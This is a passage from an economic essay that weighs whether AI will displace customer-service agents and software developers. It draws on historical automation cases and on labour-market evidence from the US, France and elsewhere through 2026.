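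The estimate applies to a fixed level of ability, and companies often pay more for the newest models. It also leaves out the cost of correcting the machine and the losses from its mistakes, which can be much larger than the machine's price. Suppose a person handles a customer's problem for $6. An AI handles it for 50 cents but passes one customer in five to a person, whose time costs $8 because those cases are harder. The average cost per customer with the AI is then $2.10.

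- If the AI's price falls 13-fold, the average cost drops to $1.64.
- If the AI passes on one customer in ten instead, the average drops to $1.30, even at the old price.
- If bad handling drives away one customer in 50, each worth $200 to the company, the average rises by $4 to $6.10, and the person was cheaper all along.

Some companies seem to have realized late how much harm mistakes do. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting human agents again. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia dropped its plan to cut 45 call-centre jobs, a plan it had justified by pointing to a new voice bot. The staff union had said calls were increasing.

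These reversals show that employers can overestimate a machine, but they are weak evidence about 2026. They happened before the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had scored above 2.5 per cent, and a better model could change whether replacing workers saves money. Employers who cut jobs too early may wait longer next time, as AT&T did after its disappointing early trials of automatic switching.

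Software errors vary in seriousness as much as translation errors do. A mistake in a web page for a village fair matters little, but one in a bank's payment system could cost more than the wages of everyone who checks the code. Banks therefore have good reason to keep people checking it.

### Whether cheaper work brings more work

Amodei's optimistic argument of May 2026 depends on rising demand. If AI does 90 per cent of a job, he said, people will fill their time with the remaining 10 per cent and become about ten times as productive. He drew on the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, treats the argument as a change in his position.

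If AI automates nine-tenths of the labour in making a product, employment holds steady only if customers buy ten times as much. Where wages are 80 per cent of the cost, the automation cuts the price by 72 per cent at most, so the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 1.8. Where wages are half of the cost, it would have to be about 3.9. Bessen's estimates for cotton and steel never got that high, but his estimate for early motor vehicles did.

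Automation is probably less likely to reduce jobs in software than in most industries, because lower prices could attract many new buyers. Most of the cost of software is wages, and many small businesses have never been able to afford a program of their own. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 426,700 computer programmers and 909,600 software engineers in 2008. By 2018 there were 250,300 programmers and 1,365,500 software developers, as the Bureau now called the engineers. The two groups together grew by about 21 per cent, almost three times as fast as employment in general, during a decade when free code libraries and rented servers made programs quicker to build. That growth is consistent with elastic demand, although the spread of smartphones would have created work for developers anyway.

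Customer service jobs have much weaker prospects. People contact a company because something has gone wrong, and few would do so more often because support became cheaper to provide. Companies might offer cheaper support at night or in more languages, but AI would do most of that extra work.

Economists who model AI disagree about the elasticity. Autor and Thompson assume it is above 1, while Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5. At that value, cutting a task's price to a quarter roughly doubles the quantity and halves spending on it. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates lie on both sides of 1. Some of the economists who commented on their model doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

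### Which skills AI takes over

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson apply their expertise model to senior and junior software engineers. AI takes over the easier parts of a senior engineer's job, such as writing routine code and looking up commands. That leaves design and difficult problems, so senior engineers' pay should rise. Basic programming was the expert part of a junior engineer's job, and AI now does it faster and more cheaply. The model predicts lower pay for beginners but possibly more of them, because people who know what they want to build could enter the field without deep technical training.

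Amodei expects fewer entry-level jobs, while Autor and Thompson expect worse-paid ones that may be more numerous. Employment and pay figures can test this difference. If beginners' jobs and pay both fall, the likelier explanation is that companies want fewer beginners. For example, a company may prefer to give the AI to a senior engineer instead of hiring a cheaper junior.

Employers can't all go without entry-level engineers indefinitely, because senior engineers have to learn somewhere. Autor and Thompson expect something like medical residencies or apprenticeships to replace the missing entry-level jobs if experienced workers are valuable enough. That could take years, because each employer would rather another employer paid for the training.

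In customer service, the effect depends on whether the AI helps agents or answers customers itself. Autor and Thompson cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that AI tools helped new agents reach mastery sooner. That makes experience less scarce, opens the job to more people and holds down pay. But if the AI handles the routine questions and passes on only the hard cases, fewer agents remain, and they need more skill than before. A company can move from the first arrangement to the second without changing its software supplier.

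Autor and Thompson's model has no track record as a forecast, and they say the work so far "predicts the past". In the model, machines also never take over generic tasks, such as replying politely to a simple question.

### Whether customers still need the workplace

Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, compares today's AI with the cash machine because it automates some tasks but leaves the structure of work in place. He expects large job losses only when companies reorganise their business around AI. Mobile banking was such a change. In 2007, 36 per cent of customers called branches their main way of banking, compared with 9 per cent in 2025. He adds that mobile banking also depended on an American act of 2000, which gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as ink ones.

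Schickling's comparison is useful, but his evidence that AI is still in its cash-machine phase is mostly that jobs have held up. Teller jobs also held up until about 2010, so employment figures would look much the same just before the change as they did ten years earlier.

Customer-service agents are already easy to bypass. Customers already contact companies by phone or chat, so an AI can answer without customers having to do anything differently. This is easier than the switch to dial telephones, which subscribers had to learn to use. The remaining question is how many kinds of request the AI can handle. If it can explain a bill but can't issue a refund, customers who want a refund will still need the call centre.

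The bypass in software looks more like the one in desktop publishing. If a shop owner can describe a booking page to an AI and get a working one, the owner no longer needs a developer for it, just as designers stopped needing typesetters. But a company whose staff depend on a large shared system still needs someone to keep it running.

| Occupation, December 2026 | Share of the job | Machine cheaper? | Could demand keep up? | Skill taken | Bypass? |
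|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agents | probably most | for routine contacts | no | depends on how companies use it | yes |
| Software developers | part, rising | for writing code | plausibly | easy part for seniors, expert part for juniors | partly |

The combined rule predicts that customer-service agents will lose more than a quarter of their jobs, because they meet both the task-share and bypass checks. It makes no such prediction yet for developers, although two of its three misses, typesetters and bookkeepers, looked much like them. The rule covers losses over forty years, whereas Amodei's forecast was for five. Sound film halved the number of theatre musicians in two years, so losses that fast have happened in a narrow occupation, but none of the historical cases had such a loss across a group as broad as entry-level white-collar workers.

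### The case for slow change

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) give reasons in *Messy Jobs* to expect most white-collar jobs to last. They argue that employers pay for bundles of tasks, and that AI removes a task from a job only if someone can separate it cheaply from the rest. If so, the bundle is weak and the job shrinks to the remaining tasks. In a strong bundle, where separation is expensive, the worker uses AI for part of the work and still sells the whole service.

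Garicano's essay names three things that make a bundle strong:

1. Nobody can predict which tasks a customer will need. A routine call may turn into a difficult one, and switching between machine and person takes time.
2. Doing one task makes the worker better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better.
3. Outsiders can't tell who caused a bad result, so clients and regulators want a person to hold responsible.

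Some jobs have more than one of these features. Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026) quotes Garicano's example of a factory's head of engineering, who chooses machines, hires people, plans the layout and negotiates with workers and bosses. Much of what she knows is local and isn't in any textbook. Garicano adds that organisations need people with authority, because someone has to decide between departments that want the same money, and the losers accept the decision more easily from a person they can blame or sack.

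Wu's best evidence on customer service comes from a company he spent time with in Hangzhou, which had used a specialised AI model for two years. The company still needed human agents to notice what customers were not saying and to avoid arguments that would end up on social media. A senior manager said that switching between AI and people would take too much coordination.

The cost of switching would disappear if the AI could handle the difficult cases too. Likewise, in Feigenbaum and Gross's model of AT&T, automating half of the work can raise costs while automating all of it cuts them. Tasks that are hard to separate can therefore delay a machine for decades and then let it take over the whole job at once.

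Legal responsibility may protect the job of the person who signs more than the jobs of her colleagues. A company needs someone to answer for a decision, but one accountant can sign many audits that AI has prepared. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire legal standing, but notes that the courts, registers and licences that support human managers took centuries to build.

AI may also weaken the reasons for bundling. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a company weighing the higher pay that a broad job requires against the time lost when narrow jobs pass work between people. If a worker earns $60 an hour, a ten-minute wait at each hand-over costs $10. If AI does the skilled part and leaves only checking, a worker on $24 an hour can do the job and the same wait costs $4, so splitting the job becomes cheaper. Lower skill requirements also make broad jobs cheaper to staff,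 so the model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) adds that AI can change which tasks make up a job without fully automating any of them, by making it easier to hand over the background needed for a piece of work. Garicano seems to see the same danger, since he called unbundling the real threat to workers in a July talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026).

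The theory would be more useful for forecasting if it identified strong bundles in advance. Garicano's clearest example of a weak one is the travel agent, whose booking work went online. Travel agent employment has fallen more than 60 per cent from its peak around 2000, while average pay has risen from 87 to 99 per cent of the private-sector average, perhaps partly because lower-paid agents left. Garicano identified this bundle as weak after the jobs had gone, and he said in the same talk that we lack good research on which bundles will survive. *Messy Jobs* gives strong reasons to doubt that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs will disappear by 2030, but weaker reasons to think that any particular job is safe.

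### The case that history misleads

Amodei replies that AI is broader than earlier machines. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Saanya Ojha summarises his January 2026 essay as arguing that tractors changed farming and computers changed offices, but AI is aimed at thinking in general. Amodei called it a "general labor substitute for humans" in the essay. A person who loses one job to AI may find that it can also do the jobs she would normally move to.

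When dial exchanges replaced telephone operators, employment among young women held steady because offices and restaurants hired more young women. The automatic switch could only connect calls. A machine that could also type letters and take a doctor's notes would have closed off the office jobs and left only the worse-paid restaurant ones.

New kinds of work have absorbed even more people over longer periods. Autor and Thompson cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940. If machines take over *L* hours of work and can do a share *a* of any new work from the start, the economy has to create *L*/(1 − *a*) hours of new work to replace the hours people lost. With earlier machines *a* was often close to zero, so replacing 100 lost hours took about 100 new ones. If AI could do 80 per cent of the new work, it would take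 500.

Autor and Thompson argue that AI differs from earlier machines in how it learns. Taking over things that only people could do does not set it apart, because machines have always done that, from sewing to arithmetic. Programmers used to have to spell out every rule, so computers could not do tasks that people do without being able to explain them, such as recognising a face or making a persuasive argument. AI learns such tasks from examples. Mokyr and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier predictions partly to the limited range of things that machines could do, an explanation that becomes less reassuring as the range grows.

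Several things could still keep *a* well below 1. New work may be physical, and Korinek and colleagues assume no rapid progress in robots before 2030. Customers may prefer that a person do the work. Garicano cites an experiment by Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel in which the extra amount people would pay for an exclusive item fell by half when a machine had made it. Installing new technology also creates work. Autor and Thompson list "forward deployed engineers", who adapt software on a customer's premises, among the job titles only recently added to American statistics.

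*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports the argument that even AI able to do everything would leave most jobs alone because they are not worth the trouble of automating. Simon similarly argued in 1960 that machines would be used where their advantage over people is largest. If so, people will probably still have some work, but it won't necessarily pay well, because an employer will not pay a person much more than a machine would cost. If that cost keeps falling 13-fold a year, the limit on pay will fall too.

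Human help can also be temporary. For a short time, teams of people and computers played better chess than either did alone, until human help no longer improved the computers' play. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be going the same way. They are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050. Their prediction does not contradict Amodei's, since most adults would still have jobs at 20 per cent unemployment.

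Anthropic's scenarios can't show whether AI will do the new work. In the extreme one, Korinek and colleagues assumed that AI creates essentially no new knowledge tasks for people. Better evidence would come from occupations that appear after 2026, if researchers recorded how much of the work people did in the first years and how much they still did five years later.

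## What labour-market data on AI show so far

Economists have about four years of data on jobs since ChatGPT's public release in November 2022. Total employment has held up, even in the occupations most exposed to AI. But employers in the United States and France have cut their hiring of young people much more in those occupations than in others. A fall in hiring can be an early sign that an occupation is shrinking, but an ordinary slump can also cause one, so most of the debate is about the cause.

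### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks.

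Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the two most exposed groups in 2022, there were about 89 in 2026, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if their employment had grown as fast as in the other three. About half of this widely quoted 19 per cent gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

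Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A general decline in these occupations would probably have hurt older workers too, although employers in a slump often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and new hires tend to be young.

The estimate has changed partly because the method has. The August 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* gave a relative decline of 13 per cent, after allowing for anything that affected a whole firm at once. A later version gave 16 per cent. The 2026 version uses the simpler calculation above, which gives 15 per cent for July 2025 and 19 per cent for June 2026, so the gap grew by 4 percentage points in eleven months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also improved their matching of job titles to occupations, and found that this affected the estimates that allow for firm-wide effects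 more than the simpler ones.

The gap may be smaller in the country as a whole, because ADP's clients are larger than the average firm. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young people's employment grew 2 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group between 2022 and 2024, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in the ADP data for the same period was 13 points.

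The two sources match closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than the others and ADP shows them doing slightly worse. In 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey, which may explain part of the difference. The evidence for a large gap is therefore good for white-collar industries but uncertain for the whole economy.

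### Hiring and departures

Since 2022, hiring has fallen more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The share of young workers leaving their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations, so dismissals do not explain the gap in the ADP data.

*Generative AI* (October 2026), a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the French central bank, found a similar pattern in France using records of hires and departures in more than 1,500 occupations. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The most exposed occupations took on about 75,000 fewer young people a year. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations is smaller for older workers, according to Journal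 du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

Departures fell as well, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least. Hires per departure, a better guide to whether employers are replacing people who leave, fell by about 7 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by less than 2 per cent in the least, a gap of about 5 points instead of 21. This ratio may understate the effect of AI, since people are less likely to quit when they see few openings elsewhere. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

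Canadian evidence is more mixed. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* reports some signs that work has become harder to find in the most exposed occupations.

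Payroll averages may also hide some dismissals. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) look for them in unemployment insurance claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the Californian results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees.

### New graduates

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the Census Bureau, compares graduates by the subject they studied. For new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Their earnings fell much more than teenagers' earnings did after the dial changeovers.

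Unemployment figures are less alarming. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026, when many new graduates are looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment had not jumped compared with earlier summers, nor had it risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who said they wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

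Both studies can be right, because a graduate who wanted to write software but works in a shop counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons also cover all recent graduates, which would dilute any trouble in a few subjects, and a household survey includes few graduates in those subjects.

### Employment as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale University measures how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, because large-scale automation by AI would move workers out of the most exposed jobs. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes the mix as broadly stable at the first reading, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that in June 2026 the lab also found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. The mix was changing about as fast as it did in the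 1980s, when computers spread, and the 1990s, when the internet did.

The Yale result does not rule out a serious problem for young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19 per cent shortfall among those workers amounts to at most about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample, too few to change the mix of occupations much.

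European studies have also found little effect on total employment. AFP's *AI not hitting European jobs for now* (2026) reports that economists at the European Central Bank compared 5,000 firms and found only minor effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect of AI chatbots in any occupation and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. This is strong evidence about chatbots up to 2024, when the surveys ended, but AI has improved a great deal since then.

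### Customer-service agents and software developers

In the ADP data, employment of young workers fell in both occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations stayed fairly stable or kept growing, according to a policy brief from the Stanford institute SIEPR. The combined rule predicts that customer-service agents will lose more than a quarter of their jobs. If that is right, the loss has so far begun only among the youngest agents.

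Software jobs were already declining before AI could write much code. ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. ChatGPT had been available for only 14 months by then, so it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the decline.

Later figures are more worrying for programmers. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports signs that employment in computer programming fell over the previous two years, while the industry's value added (roughly its sales minus what it buys from other firms) rose in both the United States and France. Output per worker is therefore growing faster than output, the combination that put the bottle blowers out of work. Cheaper code may still bring in enough new customers to reverse this, but so far it hasn't. Offshoring could produce the same figures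 in either country. Young IT workers in Quebec have also lost jobs since ChatGPT appeared, but Institut du Québec (2026) could not establish that AI was the cause.

In the ADP data so far, there are fewer young developers, and for a time after ChatGPT's release their base pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay. This differs from Autor and Thompson's model, which suggests that young developers might become cheaper and more numerous. Employers may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise young developers' average pay even if no one got a raise.

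### Pay

In most other exposed occupations, base pay has moved much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new recruits, because average pay can rise when the lowest-paid leave. Real pay for those who stayed grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits had no obvious connection with exposure.

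These figures leave out bonuses, commission and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that are most exposed to AI. Salaries also change more slowly than the piece rates paid to hand-loom weavers or freelance translators, so steady salaries are weaker evidence that a job is safe than steady piece rates would be.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, report the opposite pattern. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of how people use Claude. In the most exposed occupations, real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. For service workers it was 24.3 per cent lower. AI alone is unlikely to have caused a drop that large, since Kogan and colleagues found far smaller losses from earlier labour-saving inventions. The end of the large raises that low-paid workers received after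 the pandemic may explain some of it. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment company, and their study uses occupational averages.

### Output per worker

If AI had made 5 per cent of American workers unnecessary without reducing output, output per worker would be about 5 per cent higher than otherwise. A jump of that size would be hard to miss, and it has not appeared. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent so far. That spending supports some jobs, but it is too small to hide more than a little displacement.

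Companies' own reports suggest that the gains are still spreading. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French firms with at least 20 employees for the Banque de France between February and April. Of these firms, 67 per cent used generative AI, and 31 per cent of those users had already seen productivity gains. Among all firms, 38 per cent said their main obstacle to using it more was a lack of uses for it. In the Danish study, chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Employers would find it hard to turn such small, scattered savings into job cuts.

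### What else could explain the gap

Interest rates are the main rival explanation. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. They argue that this drop in vacancies led to the later fall in employment, because employers were no longer replacing people who left.

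Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single cut in hiring keeps lowering headcount for years. A quarter of 22- to 25-year-olds grow too old for the group each year, and others leave their jobs sooner. If between 25 and 40 per cent leave the group each year, one cut in hiring in late 2022 would have widened the gap from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 17 or 18 per cent in June 2026, compared with the 19 per cent it actually reached.

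A direct test provides better evidence against the explanation that interest rates caused the gap. Young people's employment growth differed by 17.9 percentage points between the occupations most and least exposed to AI, and by 17.8 points after allowing for how strongly each occupation had reacted to earlier changes in interest rates. Some work that is sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, has little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and works best for industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office work.

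Technology companies' cutbacks after heavy hiring during the pandemic cannot account for most of the gap. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly.

The pandemic boom raises a harder problem because it went beyond technology firms. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points from 2018–19 to mid-2020. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and by mid-2026 relative employment was about 17 points below its 2018–19 level. It therefore fell by about 0.45 of a point a month between mid-2020 and ChatGPT's release, and by about 0.4 of a point a month afterwards.

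The earlier fall may have been the start of a lasting trend, which could explain the whole gap without AI. Or it may have been only the end of a temporary boom, in which case it should have stopped once employment was back to normal, and something else must have driven the fall after 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the second explanation. The timing alone doesn't show which is right, because identifying the trend would require four years of normal data from before the pandemic.

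The effects of remote work and offshoring are also hard to separate from those of AI, because many exposed jobs can be done from home, and those are easier to send abroad. Lambert and Schindler, whose 2026 study Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and employment. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of higher graduate unemployment in 2026 in occupations that allow remote work. In the ADP data, the gap also appears among jobs that people cannot do from home, so remote work and offshoring are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the exposed jobs in that group include bank tellers and bookkeepers, whose numbers were falling for other reasons long before ChatGPT.

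Adjusting for education narrows the gap most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves from 18 points to 9, which is only just distinguishable from chance. Adding interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is not distinguishable from chance. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect.

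DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, found that estimates of the share of jobs AI could affect range from 5 to 60 per cent, depending on how exposure is measured. The payroll comparison depends only on how the measures rank occupations. Five other rankings gave similar results, and in each, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 10 to 13 per cent. However, white-collar jobs tend to rank high on all the rankings, so the similar results cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other trouble in white-collar work.

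The best evidence that AI is a cause comes from how people use it. Anthropic's data on Claude separate tasks that people hand over from tasks they do with its help. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over was common. Growth in young workers' jobs was about 10 per cent lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on that measure, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Occupations where people mostly used Claude for help showed no such pattern. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this difference, so AI probably explains some of the gap, but none of these studies can show how much.

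### Four years after earlier machines arrived

Older cases help show how reassuring a steady headcount should be. The table shows employment three or four years after each machine began to spread, or the nearest figures available.

| Machine and starting date | Workers | Three or four years later | Eventual loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype, 1886 | typesetters | few machines in use | not for decades |
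| Bottle machine, 1905 | glass-bottle blowers | up 20% by 1907, down 12% by 1909 | yes |
| Dial telephones, 1919 | operators, nationally | still rising | yes |
| Sound film, 1927 | theatre musicians | down by half | yes |
| Cash machines, 1977 | bank tellers | still rising | not from this machine |
| Spreadsheets, 1979 | bookkeepers | flat | yes |
| Spreadsheets, 1979 | accountants | no sign of loss | no |
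| Smartphones, 2007 | bank tellers | about the same | yes |

Three of the five occupations that eventually lost many jobs looked safe at this stage, as did all three that kept them. A steady headcount should therefore lower an initial one-in-two estimate of heavy job losses only to about three in eight. Eight cases are too few for a precise figure, but a steady headcount is clearly weak evidence about the next twenty years. It does make a collapse as fast as the cinema musicians' less likely.

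The starting date for AI is also debatable. The table would count from ChatGPT in 2022, but as late as October 2025 AI agents could complete hardly any of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The ADP figures stop in June 2026 and the French ones in March. If the count should instead start with AI that can finish whole projects, these studies cover only the first few months.
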